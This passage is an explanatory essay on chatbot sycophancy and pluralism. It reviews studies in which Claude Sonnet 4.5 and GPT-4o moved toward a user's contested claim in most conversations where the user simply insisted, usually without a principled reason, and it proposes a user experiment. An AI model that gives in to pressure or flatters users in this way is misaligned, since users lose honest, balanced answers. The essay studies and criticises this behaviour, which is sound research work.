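Chatbots also hide disagreement by agreeing with the user, a tendency called sycophancy. Suppose one user asks whether the 3–2 post is just teasing, another asks whether it contains a slur, and the chatbot says yes to both. Both views appear in its answers, but neither user learns about the other view.

To measure this, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, broke Reddit comments on subjective questions into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's answer covered. Answers covered fewer of the claims when the user revealed a belief. The dataset contains about 1,200 threads, and they acknowledge that Reddit users are not representative and that the results are specific to the platform. These limitations matter less for this finding than for a claim about public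 opinion, because the study compares answers to the same question with and without the user's belief.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that measuring the range of a model's answers is not enough, because pluralism must also show in how the model responds when a user challenges it. They say the model should acknowledge that its view is partial, name the conflict with other views, and change its position only for a reason. They score a reply by multiplying its scores for these three parts, so a reply that lacks any one of them gets zero.

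Researchers wrote 198 short conversations in which a user makes a contested claim and then insists on it without giving new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of them, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of a subset of 100. Coders judged that only 18% of Claude's revisions and 11% of GPT-4o's had a principled basis. Both models held their position best when the claim was factual and could be checked.

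The study is small, as Vishwarupe and colleagues stress, and its design favours low scores. Users never offered new evidence, so a model had a good reason to revise only if it found one itself. Coders also counted unclear cases as giving in. In a third of the conversations the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it might have improved the answer.

The reported average score of 0.21 also conflicts with the score's definition. Claude acknowledged that its view was partial in only 11.6% of its second replies, and all other replies should have scored zero, so the average could not exceed 0.116. The rates at which the models shifted don't depend on this score and are the more useful evidence.

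Deciding what counts as a reason is hard, and Vishwarupe and colleagues recognise that their coding rules may favour researchers' ideas of evidence. A user who calls the chatbot oversensitive about the 3–2 post is applying pressure, and the chatbot should continue to mention the possible slur. But if the user has moderated the forum and says that the nickname is harmless there, the chatbot should take that into account as evidence, even without a published source, and explain what changed.

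### Whether it helps users

Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that visible disagreement helps people calibrate their confidence, but they cite no experiment in which users saw disagreement in a model's answers. The studies of coverage don't test this claim either. OvertonBench participants said whether a reply represented their own view, which doesn't show whether they learned anything about other people's views.

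In some experiments, annotators benefited from exchanging reasons but not from seeing votes alone, which suggests that giving users a summary of positions is better than giving them only a score. But persuasive arguments also misled some annotators, and users may be just as vulnerable when a chatbot presents a weak minority view fluently.

A team can test this before release by randomly showing users one of the four forms from the start of this section, on posts whose status experts have checked, and recording each user's decision and confidence. If confidence in the majority label falls from 80% to 65% whether the label is right or wrong, the display has only made users more doubtful. If confidence falls to 50% when the label is wrong but stays near 80% when it is right, the display has helped users tell right labels from wrong ones.

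Detecting a rise in correct decisions from 60% to 70% takes about 350 independent decisions for each form, and more if the same people judge many posts. The test should include both posts where a small minority is plainly mistaken and posts where it knows something the majority doesn't. Otherwise the team might adopt a display that helps users recognize slurs but also makes them doubt a sound consensus.
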